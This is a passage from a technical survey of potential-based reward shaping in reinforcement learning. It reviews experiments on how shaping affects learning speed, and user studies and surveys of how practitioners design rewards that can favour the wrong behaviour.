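Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the agent may find that policy sooner, later or never. This guarantee is about the returns of whole episodes, while a learning algorithm responds to individual rewards and, early in training, can compare them only with inaccurate estimates.

Even in the six-cell corridor, shaping can stop an agent from ever reaching the goal. The Q-learning agent described earlier starts every estimate at 0, always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. With the sparse reward, it needs 80 steps on average before it always takes the direct route. Shaping with a potential of −0.1 times the distance to the goal makes moving right earn more than moving left in every cell. In cell 0, the agent is equally likely to try either move first. If it moves left, it hits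 the wall and receives 0.05. The estimate for moving left is then above 0, while the estimate for moving right is still 0, so the agent keeps moving left forever. In each later cell, trying left first also traps it in a loop. It reaches the goal only if it chooses right five times in a row, which happens in one run in 32.

Adding 0.5 to the potential of every cell except the goal fixes this. Hitting the wall now earns 0, and stepping back lowers that move's estimated value below 0, so the agent doesn't repeat it.

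| Reward | Average steps before the agent always takes the direct route |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 80 |
| Shaped, Φ = −0.1 × distance | Never, in 31 runs out of 32 |
| Shaped, the same Φ plus 0.5 | 10 |

Both potentials carry the same information about distance, and the optimal policy is the same in all three rows. An agent that sometimes acts at random would eventually escape from the wall, but it would waste time there first.

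### The per-step term

The shaping reward for any step that doesn't end the episode has two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part rewards progress. The second depends only on where the agent ends up, so the agent receives it even when standing still. If the potential is negative, the second part is a small bonus that grows with distance from the goal. At the corridor wall it is (0.9 − 1) × (−0.5) = 0.05. If the potential is positive, it is a small penalty. Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state lowers the reward for each ordinary step by (1 − γ)c and the reward for the last step by c.

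Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which constant to add. Suppose every estimate starts at Q₀ and an ordinary step has a task reward of r. For a potential scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the constant is

r/(1 − γ) − Q₀.

The first term is the return from wandering forever, and subtracting Q₀ cancels the starting estimates. Shaping is equivalent to changing those estimates, so with this potential the agent begins as if each state were worth the return from wandering plus a bonus for being close to the goal. The first corridor potential was below this level, so any move the agent tried looked better than the moves it had not tried.

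On a grid with a reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko started the estimates at −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value, only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. Without the matching constant, even a perfect potential, Φ = V\*, can fail. In a deterministic task, this potential gives the best action a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action less, so the immediate reward identifies the best action. But on a 25 × 25 grid, agents that started with estimates of 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

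The constant can cause problems when episodes end. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, it is about −20, so the agent gets a shaping reward of about 20 whenever an episode ends. The experiments treated timeouts as endings too, and in some runs the agent kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. A large positive constant instead penalises finishing. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) therefore keeps the potential below 0.9 when the goal reward is 1, so the total reward for the last step is always at least 0.1.

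The constant also matters for neural networks, whose starting estimates are only roughly known. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 per step. Of the constants tested with DQN, only zero and the one that cancels the step penalty led to reliable learning, and the latter gave the best policies.

No constant added to the potential gives every shaping reward the right sign. When the potential is positive, a step that increases it by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99 and Φ = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.009. A robot that acts a hundred times a second may rarely improve by that much in one step.

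### What a good potential saves

Laud and DeJong explain the benefit of shaping through the reward horizon, the number of steps the agent must look ahead to identify the best first action from the rewards. The best plan of that length must start with the right action, and its average return must be clearly distinguishable from noise. They also define the critical region as the set of states that the optimal policy visits. Their algorithm tries every plan up to the reward horizon from each state it needs to learn. Its learning time doesn't depend on the total number of states but grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and no randomness, there are 2 plans for a horizon of 1, 32 for 5 and 32,768 for 15.

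They tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping reward that already worked well and varied how often the agent received it, paying the average over each interval at its end:

| Shaping reward paid | Episodes until the walker averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
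| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

More immediate feedback sped up learning, but stretching the interval from 1 to 15 only tripled the learning time. The exponential bound is therefore far too pessimistic for this task. The experiment also provides little evidence about poor shaping rewards, since Laud and DeJong tested only the one they had already selected as their best.

A good potential can also spare the agent from exploring some states at all. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, start from UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment by counting outcomes, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and plans with the result. The designer supplies Ṽ(s), a rough estimate of V\*(s), and a factor β such that V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state. Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, uses the estimate in two ways:

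1. It scales the exploration bonus by Ṽ. After N tries, the bonus is roughly Ṽ/√N, so the agent spends less effort on actions that lead to poor states.
2. It caps its value for each state at βṼ(s).

The cap βṼ lets the agent rule out actions. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 0.8, and another action earns nothing but leads to a state with Ṽ = 0.3. With β = 2, the second action can be worth at most 0.6, so the agent soon drops it, along with every state it can reach only through such actions. With β = 3, the cap is 0.9 and the agent has to keep trying the second action. The potential can therefore differ from V\*, but it has to be accurate enough to distinguish good actions from bad ones. If βṼ is below V\* somewhere, the agent may drop the best action.

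Gupta and colleagues bound the total return lost while learning. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term is

L β Ṽ_max √(N A T),

where L is the episode length, Ṽ_max is the largest value of Ṽ, N is the number of states the estimate can't rule out, A is the number of actions and T is the number of episodes. The average loss per episode shrinks with √(N/T), so ruling out half the states halves the number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss.

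In simulated mazes, shaping helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because it ruled out the other half. It helped less when the agent started at the far end, where all exploration led towards the goal anyway. Estimates with β of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, while a much larger β slowed learning. Capping the values helped more than scaling the bonus.

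The researchers made Ṽ by distorting the true V\*, which a designer doesn't have. The theorem shows which information is useful, but it doesn't cover an ordinary algorithm trained on R + F, because UCBVI-Shaped doesn't add F to the reward.

A good potential may help much less when exploration is not the problem. Value iteration updates every state at once, so it doesn't need to explore to find the goal. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that a potential close to V\* reduces the iterations needed to guarantee a given accuracy. At γ = 0.99, reducing an initial error of 1 to 0.01 takes 459 iterations, and a potential that halves the initial error saves only 69 of them.

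### Straight lines and shortest paths

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compared two natural potentials on two small navigation tasks. In both, an agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner, and a line with a single opening blocks the way. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where entering the lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area.

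The task reward was 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324) for reaching the goal within 324 steps, and 0 otherwise. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. Both equalled −1 at the start and 0 wherever the task ended. The naive bonus rewarded any reduction in the straight-line distance, with no penalty for moving away.

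The researchers trained PPO for three million steps per run, with the same settings throughout. There were 160 runs, ten for each combination of task, view and reward. They registered their main comparisons in advance, which made it harder to pick favourable ones afterwards. The main measure was the area under the success curve, roughly the average success rate over the whole of training:

| Task and view | Sparse | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Naive bonus |
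|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential improved on the sparse reward. The advantage was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the evidence was stronger with the smaller view (p = 0.007). Agents trained on the sparse reward had mostly failed to find the opening in the lava. In a check of five of them, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended without the agent crossing the line of lava. The shortest path goes through the opening and so avoids the lava that often blocks the straight line to the goal.

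The potential also gave the agent information it couldn't observe, since the shortest path depends on the whole map. The study doesn't separate the value of that information from the value of delivering it as a reward. To provide the information in either form, the designer needs a map during training.

On SimpleCrossing with the larger view, agents already learned so well from the sparse reward that shaping had almost nothing to add. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning significantly slower than no shaping (p = 0.002). Müller and Kudenko (2026) train a potential on a small vision-language model's judgements of which of two images is closer to the goal, and they argue that wrong judgements only reduce the gain in speed. The SimpleCrossing result shows that a poor potential can also slow learning down.

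All 20 runs with the naive bonus failed, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. A round trip between two cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118. With discounting, repeated trips add up to about 2.0, roughly as much as walking to the goal and collecting the bonuses on the way.

### Early deaths

Straight-line shaping also more than doubled the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps:

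| View | Sparse | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| 5 × 5 | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

The cause is probably the rule that the potential must be zero where the task ends. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. As with the trapdoor in the corridor, this bonus doesn't make failing optimal, but the agent still has to learn that.

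Both potentials reward death in this way. The straight-line potential may have caused more deaths because it also rewards the agent for walking up to the lava, while the shortest-path potential leads the agent to the opening.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells beside the lava. This made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. The change penalises the agent for approaching the lava, but the step into the lava cancels that penalty because it earns −Φ(s). A designer who needs the agent to avoid danger while it learns, for example on a real robot, can't do this by adjusting the potential alone.

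### Runs that never learned

With the smaller view on SimpleCrossing, all 10 sparse runs learned, but 3 of the 10 shortest-path runs never did. The per-step term looked like the cause. Far from the goal, it adds about 0.01 to the reward on every step, or up to 3.24 over a full episode if the agent stays at its starting distance. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out had undiscounted returns of 2.5 to 2.8, compared with about 2.1 for episodes that reached the goal. With discounting, the episodes that reached the goal have the higher return, but PPO learns from short stretches of experience and, in this study, from rewards that the software had rescaled.

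To test this explanation, the researchers added 1 to the potential, which gave the agent a small penalty for standing still. Two of the 10 new runs still never learned, and the average result was no better. The per-step term therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it is enough to trap the simple Q-learning agent in the corridor.

Another possible cause is PPO's value network, the critic. With shaping, it has to learn V − Φ instead of V. If it learns this exactly, shaping no longer affects PPO's updates, so any benefit has to come while the critic is still inaccurate. But Φ depends on the agent's position on the whole map, which is hard to infer from a small view. Khabibullaev and Dandekar didn't test this explanation. Their one registered test of view size found no detectable change in the benefit of shaping.

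### The same terms as direct rewards

On real tasks, designers usually reward a desirable state directly instead of using it as a potential. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared the two approaches on a simulated humanoid learning to run. The basic reward covered speed, turning, smoothness, energy and falls. They added terms for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs, either as direct rewards or as potentials, and trained with PPO ten times on each version.

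The potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the others, but its results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for the basic reward. It was also much easier to tune. When the researchers varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based policies changed little, while large direct rewards made the agent run worse in order to hold its posture. At the normal weights, the directly rewarded robot ran at a height of 0.596 metres and the potential-based one at 0.639 metres.

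The researchers left γ out of the shaping term because training was unstable with it. This breaks the guarantee, but only mildly. Algebraically,

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′),

so it amounts to exact shaping plus a direct reward of Φ at 1% of its weight, given their γ of 0.99. In tasks that the agent can end early or put off finishing, even 1% may matter.

### The agent's own estimates as a potential

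A designer with no good potential can use the agent's current value estimates. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set Φ(s) to a constant η times the highest estimate in the state. They tested this with DQN on 40 Atari games, using six nonzero values of η and five runs for each. With the best η for each game, the score rose by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. The median score across the games rose from 45% to 60% of human level.

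Choosing the best of six settings for each game favours the shaped agent, since some settings will do well by luck. The convergence proof covers positive values of η only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The value that performed best overall was about 2.

This kind of shaping adds no knowledge about the task. If every estimate starts at 0, the shaping reward is also 0 until the agent finds its first reward, so it can't help the agent find that reward. For a simple form of value learning, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number, so η = 2 triples the learning rate. Their Atari agent used a different update, for which the equivalence is only partial, but a higher learning rate is still worth trying before this shaping.

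### When to expect a gain

Shaping is most likely to help when the sparse-reward agent rarely finds the goal and the designer knows something that narrows the search, such as which opening leads through. The potential has to reflect routes the agent can take. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite drone tests in which, at the highest speed, the success rate was 0% with rewards based on straight-line distance and 44% with rewards based on shortest-path distance, although neither reward was potential-based. They also point out that the potentials in the effective-horizon experiments ignored walls, which may be one reason shaping made little difference there.

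If the agent already finds the goal often, shaping has less to offer, and the designer still risks choosing a potential that conflicts with the starting estimates or rewards early failure. Even the best possible potential may not help if the difficulty lies elsewhere. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO in a simulated trading game with a known solution and used the exact optimal values as the potential. Over five runs, shaping gave no reliable improvement. The policy network could represent the right actions when trained on them directly, but the critic couldn't reliably rank similar actions.

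The effect of shaping also depends on the learning algorithm. *RECREG* (2026) reports that, in a grid world with safety rules, an automatically generated potential made one algorithm slightly unstable and led another to learn a policy that was safe but earned no reward. A different form of shaping, based on repeated cycles through the task, improved both.

Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues add in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that finding a good potential and the right scale for it takes extra training runs. A fair comparison with the sparse reward should count those runs and use several seeds, because the agent may never learn in some shaped runs.

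## Whether practitioners shape when they need not

Designers often shape rewards that the agent could have learned from without shaping. The best evidence is an experiment in which Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for a task where shaping was optional. Nearly all of them shaped it, and more than half submitted a reward that favours the wrong behaviour in some versions of the task. Shaping may not have been a mistake, though, because they had only an hour and fast learning counted towards their score.

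### An hour with Hungry Thirsty

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, is the 200-step food-and-water grid described earlier, in which the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. Eating keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking ends thirst, but the agent then has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each later step. Walls block some moves, so the walk between water and food takes 3 to 9 steps on a 4 × 4 grid and 5 to 16 on a 6 × 6 grid, depending on which corners the food and water are in.

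The designer sets a reward for each of four states, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty. The reward that matches the task metric, the number of fed steps, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. This reward is sparse early in training, when the agent hardly ever eats. It becomes much less sparse later, because a good policy keeps the agent fed on nearly half of all steps.

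The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four US research universities. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a class that covered it in depth. In 55 minutes, each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and trained agents, explaining their thinking as they worked. The software plotted the task metric and the return under the participant's own reward, and mapped where the agent spent its time.

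Participants had to train at least three agents, although they could train the same one three times. They then submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. Everyone received $40, and the ten whose agents had the best cumulative performance received another $10. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 the smaller one.

Every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. Even so, 29 of the 30 participants (97%) shaped the reward. Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions, and all but two tried more than one.

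Booth and colleagues then checked whether each submitted reward still favoured the right behaviour. They used value iteration to find the best policy under the participant's reward and discount factor, and compared its metric score with that of the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. A reward was valid for a layout if the two scores matched.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with them in opposite corners |
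|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The other 16 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed in at least the hardest layouts. A stuck learner can't explain these failures, although a badly chosen discount factor might explain some. Some participants may also have missed faults because of the layouts they happened to get. Each new agent trained in a random layout, so a participant who trained four agents had about a one-in-five chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners.

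### Why drinking for ever can be optimal

Participant P25 submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues report that the optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. An agent following this policy is always hungry but never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 on every step, or 60 over the episode.

To earn more, the agent has to walk to the food, eat until it becomes thirsty, and walk back. It can eat for ten steps on average, the last of which leaves it fed but thirsty. Under P25's reward, the agent earns 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65 over those ten steps, but it is hungry and thirsty all the way back and loses 1 per step. The table compares a full trip with drinking for the same number of steps, without discounting. It also includes another participant's reward, P23's [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0].

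| Reward | Food 3 steps away: trip | Food 3 steps away: drinking | Food 9 steps away: trip | Food 9 steps away: drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| P25 | 6.55 | 4.8 | 2.35 | 8.4 |
| P23 | 10.85 | 8.0 | 13.55 | 14.0 |

These are trips on which the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. The agent becomes thirsty on the way and has to go back without eating 27% of the time when the food is three steps away, and 61% of the time when it is nine steps away. When those failures are included, a trip to nearby food is worth about as much as drinking under P25's reward, and a trip to distant food is worth much less. Under P23's reward, eating is still better than drinking when the food is close but worse when it is far away, which matches what the researchers found.

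Both rewards are positive when the agent is hungry but not thirsty. Muslimani and colleagues later used rewards from this experiment to test their alignment measure.

### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

P25 reached those numbers by ranking the four conditions. Being fed and not thirsty was best, so it got 1, and being hungry and thirsty was worst, so it got −1. P25 also ranked being only hungry above being only thirsty. The ranking is sensible because an agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat. But using it as a reward was a mistake, because the agent collects the reward again on every step it stays in the same condition.

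In the transcripts, 83% of participants described rating how good each condition was, while only 30% mentioned how reward adds up or how often the agent would be in each condition. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. They cite earlier work by Knox and Stone, who found the same short-sighted approach among non-experts giving feedback to a learning agent.

The percentages cover only what participants said aloud, so some may have thought about accumulation without mentioning it. Rating conditions also doesn't always lead to a faulty reward. Of the 30 participants, 25 rated conditions and only 16 submitted a reward that failed anywhere, so at least nine of the 25 submitted a valid one. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food, but P23's own reward gave 0.5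 for that condition.

A rating of how good each state is is much more like a potential function than a reward. If P25 had kept [0, 0, 1, 1] as the reward and used the four ratings as a potential, the shaping could not have changed the optimal policy, and drinking for ever would have remained worthless. The shaping might not have sped up learning, however.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

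The experiment also tested for reward overfitting, which means tuning a reward to one algorithm or setting so that it does worse than another reward elsewhere. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric when agents train on reward r in setting D. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, all settings) < M(r₂, all settings).

To look for this, the researchers retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three algorithms with standard settings: PPO, DDQN (a variant of DQN), and A2C, which adjusts the policy directly as PPO does. They counted a participant as overfitting if any rejected reward clearly beat the submitted one with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted by this measure.

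For example, P20 tried the rewards [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1]. DDQN agents trained with them were fed for about 28 of the 200 steps, averaged over training. P20 then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], with which the agents were almost never fed.

This measure makes overfitting easy to find. A rejected reward had to be better by only 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode, and beating the submitted reward with one algorithm was enough. The retraining also left out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it can't show that the submitted reward worked better there, as the definition requires. Some participants may simply have chosen badly. When Booth and colleagues instead compared averages over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had rejected a clearly better reward. (This count excludes six people for invalid rewards, while the main results imply five.)

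The computational experiments are a more direct test. In each setting, the researchers trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by the total metric over training. They then measured how well the rankings agreed across settings. For the slower deep learning algorithms, they used 107 participant-written rewards that were valid in the easy layouts.

| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
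|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| The other five pairs among PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Most of these correlations are close to zero, so a reward's performance in one setting was almost useless for predicting its performance in another. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] were fed for about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but only six with 0.99.

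The correlations probably exaggerate the problem, because ten runs are too few to rank rewards reliably, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero. For instance, DDQN agents trained on [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] were fed for about 46 steps per episode in the first ten runs, but only about 28 in 30 further runs. That is still far above A2C's average of three, so the algorithms did differ, but by less than it first appeared. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal under a shaped reward, so some of the disagreement may reflect faulty rewards rather than differences in how fast agents learn.

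### How well the unshaped reward did

Of the 107 rewards, [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best for both PPO and A2C. The next two for both algorithms also gave 0 whenever the agent was hungry. A different reward came first for DDQN and Q-learning. All 107 rewards came from the participants' sessions, so at least one participant must have tried [0, 0, 1, 1].

The larger search gave a similar result. The best of the 5,196 rewards for Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is just the task metric scaled and shifted, 0.55 × [0, 0, 1, 1] − 0.05. Subtracting a constant is harmless here because every episode has the same length. The reward gives no credit for drinking, but the small penalty for hunger may help Q-learning explore, as a step cost does in the corridor.

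Booth and colleagues also ran this reward 1,000 times in settings where another reward had won the first search. The midpoints of their reported ranges give these averages over training:

| Q-learning setting | Winner of the first search | Fed steps per episode with the winner | Fed steps with the rescaled metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.8 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 44 | 54 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 49 | 50 |
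| Learning rate 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 38 | 27 |

The rescaled metric therefore did at least as well as the winner at both other discount factors, but clearly worse at the higher learning rate. Most rewards did not transfer well between settings, yet the one closest to the task was a good choice in several.

This also matters for research, because a reward tuned while developing one algorithm favours that algorithm when researchers use the same reward to test another. Removing a component from an algorithm may also appear to do harm only because the reward suited the complete version. Booth and colleagues recommend defining a task reward, which specifies the task, and a separate training reward, an adjustable setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. Researchers can then tune the training reward for each algorithm and compare the results on the same task reward.

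### Was the shaping unnecessary?

Booth and colleagues call the shaping unnecessary because the agents could learn without it. But they also say that rewarding the agent for not being thirsty, or penalising it for being hungry, helps many algorithms solve this task faster. The participants had good reason to want faster learning, because they were short of time and the bonus depended on cumulative performance. They also couldn't have known that the unshaped reward would rank first for two of the algorithms, since the researchers needed thousands of training runs to find that out.

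Participants could still have trained one baseline agent on [0, 0, 1, 1] and had most of the session left. On the researchers' own computer, a full run took about three minutes with DDQN, seven with PPO and nine with A2C. The number of participants who trained this baseline before they started shaping would be better evidence about needless shaping than the 97% is.

The set-up may also have encouraged shaping. Participants had to enter a separate number for each of the four conditions, which could prompt them to rate the conditions, and train at least three agents, which could prompt them to change something between runs. Some of the changes may also have left the task the same. Participants tried rewards such as [−1, −1, 10, 10], which is another rescaled version of the metric. If the 97% includes people who settled on rewards like that, it overstates how many changed the task.

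An earlier experiment shows that shaping can be worthwhile even when an agent learns without it. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018), Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues asked 32 computer science students to speed up a Q-learning agent in one of two games. The students knew some reinforcement learning but had little practical experience. They had 45 minutes to write a shaping reward and could see how well the agent did without one.

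In Pursuit, two predators chase their prey around a 20 × 20 grid. The unshaped agent learned to catch it, taking 144 turns on average over all of training and 36 by the end. With the students' shaping rewards, the averages were 45 and 25, and 15 of the 16 students' agents beat the unshaped one. Most students had simply rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey.

In Super Mario, 11 of the 16 shaped agents did worse than the unshaped one. Rewarding Mario for moving right, towards the princess, doesn't work well because he also has to avoid enemies and gaps. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the poor results to the time limit, since a good shaping reward for Mario is more complicated and each test took up to half a minute. The students were told to shape, so the experiment shows whether shaping helped but not whether they would have done it unprompted.

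Shaping a learnable reward to speed up learning is not a mistake in itself, but faster learning doesn't justify a reward that makes eating a bad choice. The stronger finding from Hungry Thirsty is therefore that 53% of the submitted rewards were invalid.

That figure is uncertain, though. With 30 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 70%. The sample also included seven undergraduates, whom many readers would not call experts. Depending on how many of the undergraduates submitted invalid rewards, between nine (39%) and 16 (70%) of the other 23 participants did. Excluding the undergraduates hardly changes the result on shaping, since at least 22 of the other 23 participants shaped their rewards.

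A more serious limitation is that all these results come from one small task. The task has an exact metric, which many real tasks lack. Its reward can't depend on the agent's position, which rules out the distance terms that designers often use. Shaping might be much more useful in a task with a single distant goal, but the designer would also have more ways to get it wrong.

### What practitioners report

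Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies' AI research divisions and two universities. All had designed a reward function in the past year, and they answered questions about the most recent one. Half had worked on a robotics task.

| Answer about the most recent reward function | Respondents out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Refined it by trial and error | 22 (92%) |
| Shaped it | 15 (63%) |
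| Did not shape it | 6 (25%) |
| Started from someone else's reward function | 15 (63%) |
| Started by specifying a performance objective | 10 (42%) |
| Changed the reward because performance had levelled off too low | 13 (54%) |
| Changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason | 11 (46%) |
| Changed the reward to close a loophole | 7 (29%) |

Respondents could choose several answers to most questions. The share who had shaped their reward is well below the 97% in the experiment. Respondents used their own definitions of shaping, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people are more likely to shape rewards in an hour with Hungry Thirsty than in their ordinary work. The survey had no question about whether the agent could have learned without shaping.

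Most respondents judged a reward by watching the trained agent (18) or plotting a performance metric (15). Only two respondents scored example trajectories, a check that would have caught P25's mistake without training an agent.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published work on self-driving cars shows how researchers shape rewards when they have more than an hour to do it. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors.

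| Finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| Clearly shaped the reward | 13 of 19 |
| Arguably shaped it | 2 of 19 |
| Did not shape it | 4 of 19 |
| Separated the shaping from the task reward, among the shaped papers examined in detail | 0 of 8 |
| Gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Designed the reward by trial and error, among those whose authors described the process | 8 of 8 |

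The shaping terms included penalties for changing lanes and for straying from the centre of the lane. Good drivers usually avoid both, but a car sometimes needs to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. Of the eight shaped papers examined in detail, only two acknowledged the shaping, and only one discussed a harmful effect, which was that its racing car kept to the middle of the track and so didn't take the best line.

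In one paper's reward for the driving simulator CARLA, the car earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses almost nothing for damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful one-kilometre trip returns 1,003, a crash halfway returns 501 and staying parked returns 0. The comparison with staying parked assumes no discounting.

All seven rewards that failed this test were shaped, and the two that passed were unshaped. This doesn't prove that shaping caused the failures. In the CARLA example, the main cause is the reward for progress, which is arguably part of the task. The two unshaped rewards were also lenient. By the researchers' estimates, driving would score higher than staying parked under one of them even if the car crashed about once per kilometre, and under the other even if it crashed about every 110 metres.

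The review shows that shaping is common in driving research and that researchers seldom check it, but it doesn't show that the shaping was unnecessary. A long drive gives little feedback before the end, so learning from the outcome alone may be impractical. One of the papers without shaping trained cars to cross intersections using rewards of −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for success, but those trips were only about 20 metres long.

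The evidence on trial and error also covers only the eight surveyed papers whose authors described how they designed their rewards. In later work, Booth and colleagues overstate the finding by writing that all the surveyed papers reported designing rewards this way.

### Later studies

A search of preprints up to late 2026 found no replication of the Hungry Thirsty experiment and no later survey of how often practitioners shape rewards unnecessarily. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that driving research still gives reward design too little attention. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still cites the same two studies, by Knox and colleagues and Booth and colleagues, as its evidence that experts design rewards by trial and error.

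The recent experiment closest to this question tests whether practitioners can tune a reward. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. Five worked without the alignment coefficient and saw only the return their weights gave each example landing. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, yet agents trained on their final rewards touched down on the landing pad in only 20% of attempts. None of the participants were undergraduates, so inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the poor rewards in Hungry Thirsty. But the researchers did not train an agent on a reward for landing alone, so the experiment does not establish whether the other terms were needed.

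## Why people and language models shape anyway

Designers usually have a reason for shaping a reward, such as a slow simulator or a success test that leaves out something they care about. Training an agent on the unshaped reward with the same budget directly tests whether shaping was necessary, but even some large projects skip that run.

### Slow simulators

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023), Pope, Ide and colleagues call reward shaping "necessary" for their AI fighter pilot. In the trials, which a US military research agency ran, programs flew simulated F-16s against each other. The simulator rewards a plane only for damaging its opponent, which must be 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a very narrow cone in front of the plane's nose. The team argued that an untrained agent might never manage this, and that the simulator was too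 slow for it to keep trying. Even with shaping, some policies took up to a month to train. The agent came second and beat an expert human pilot 5–0.

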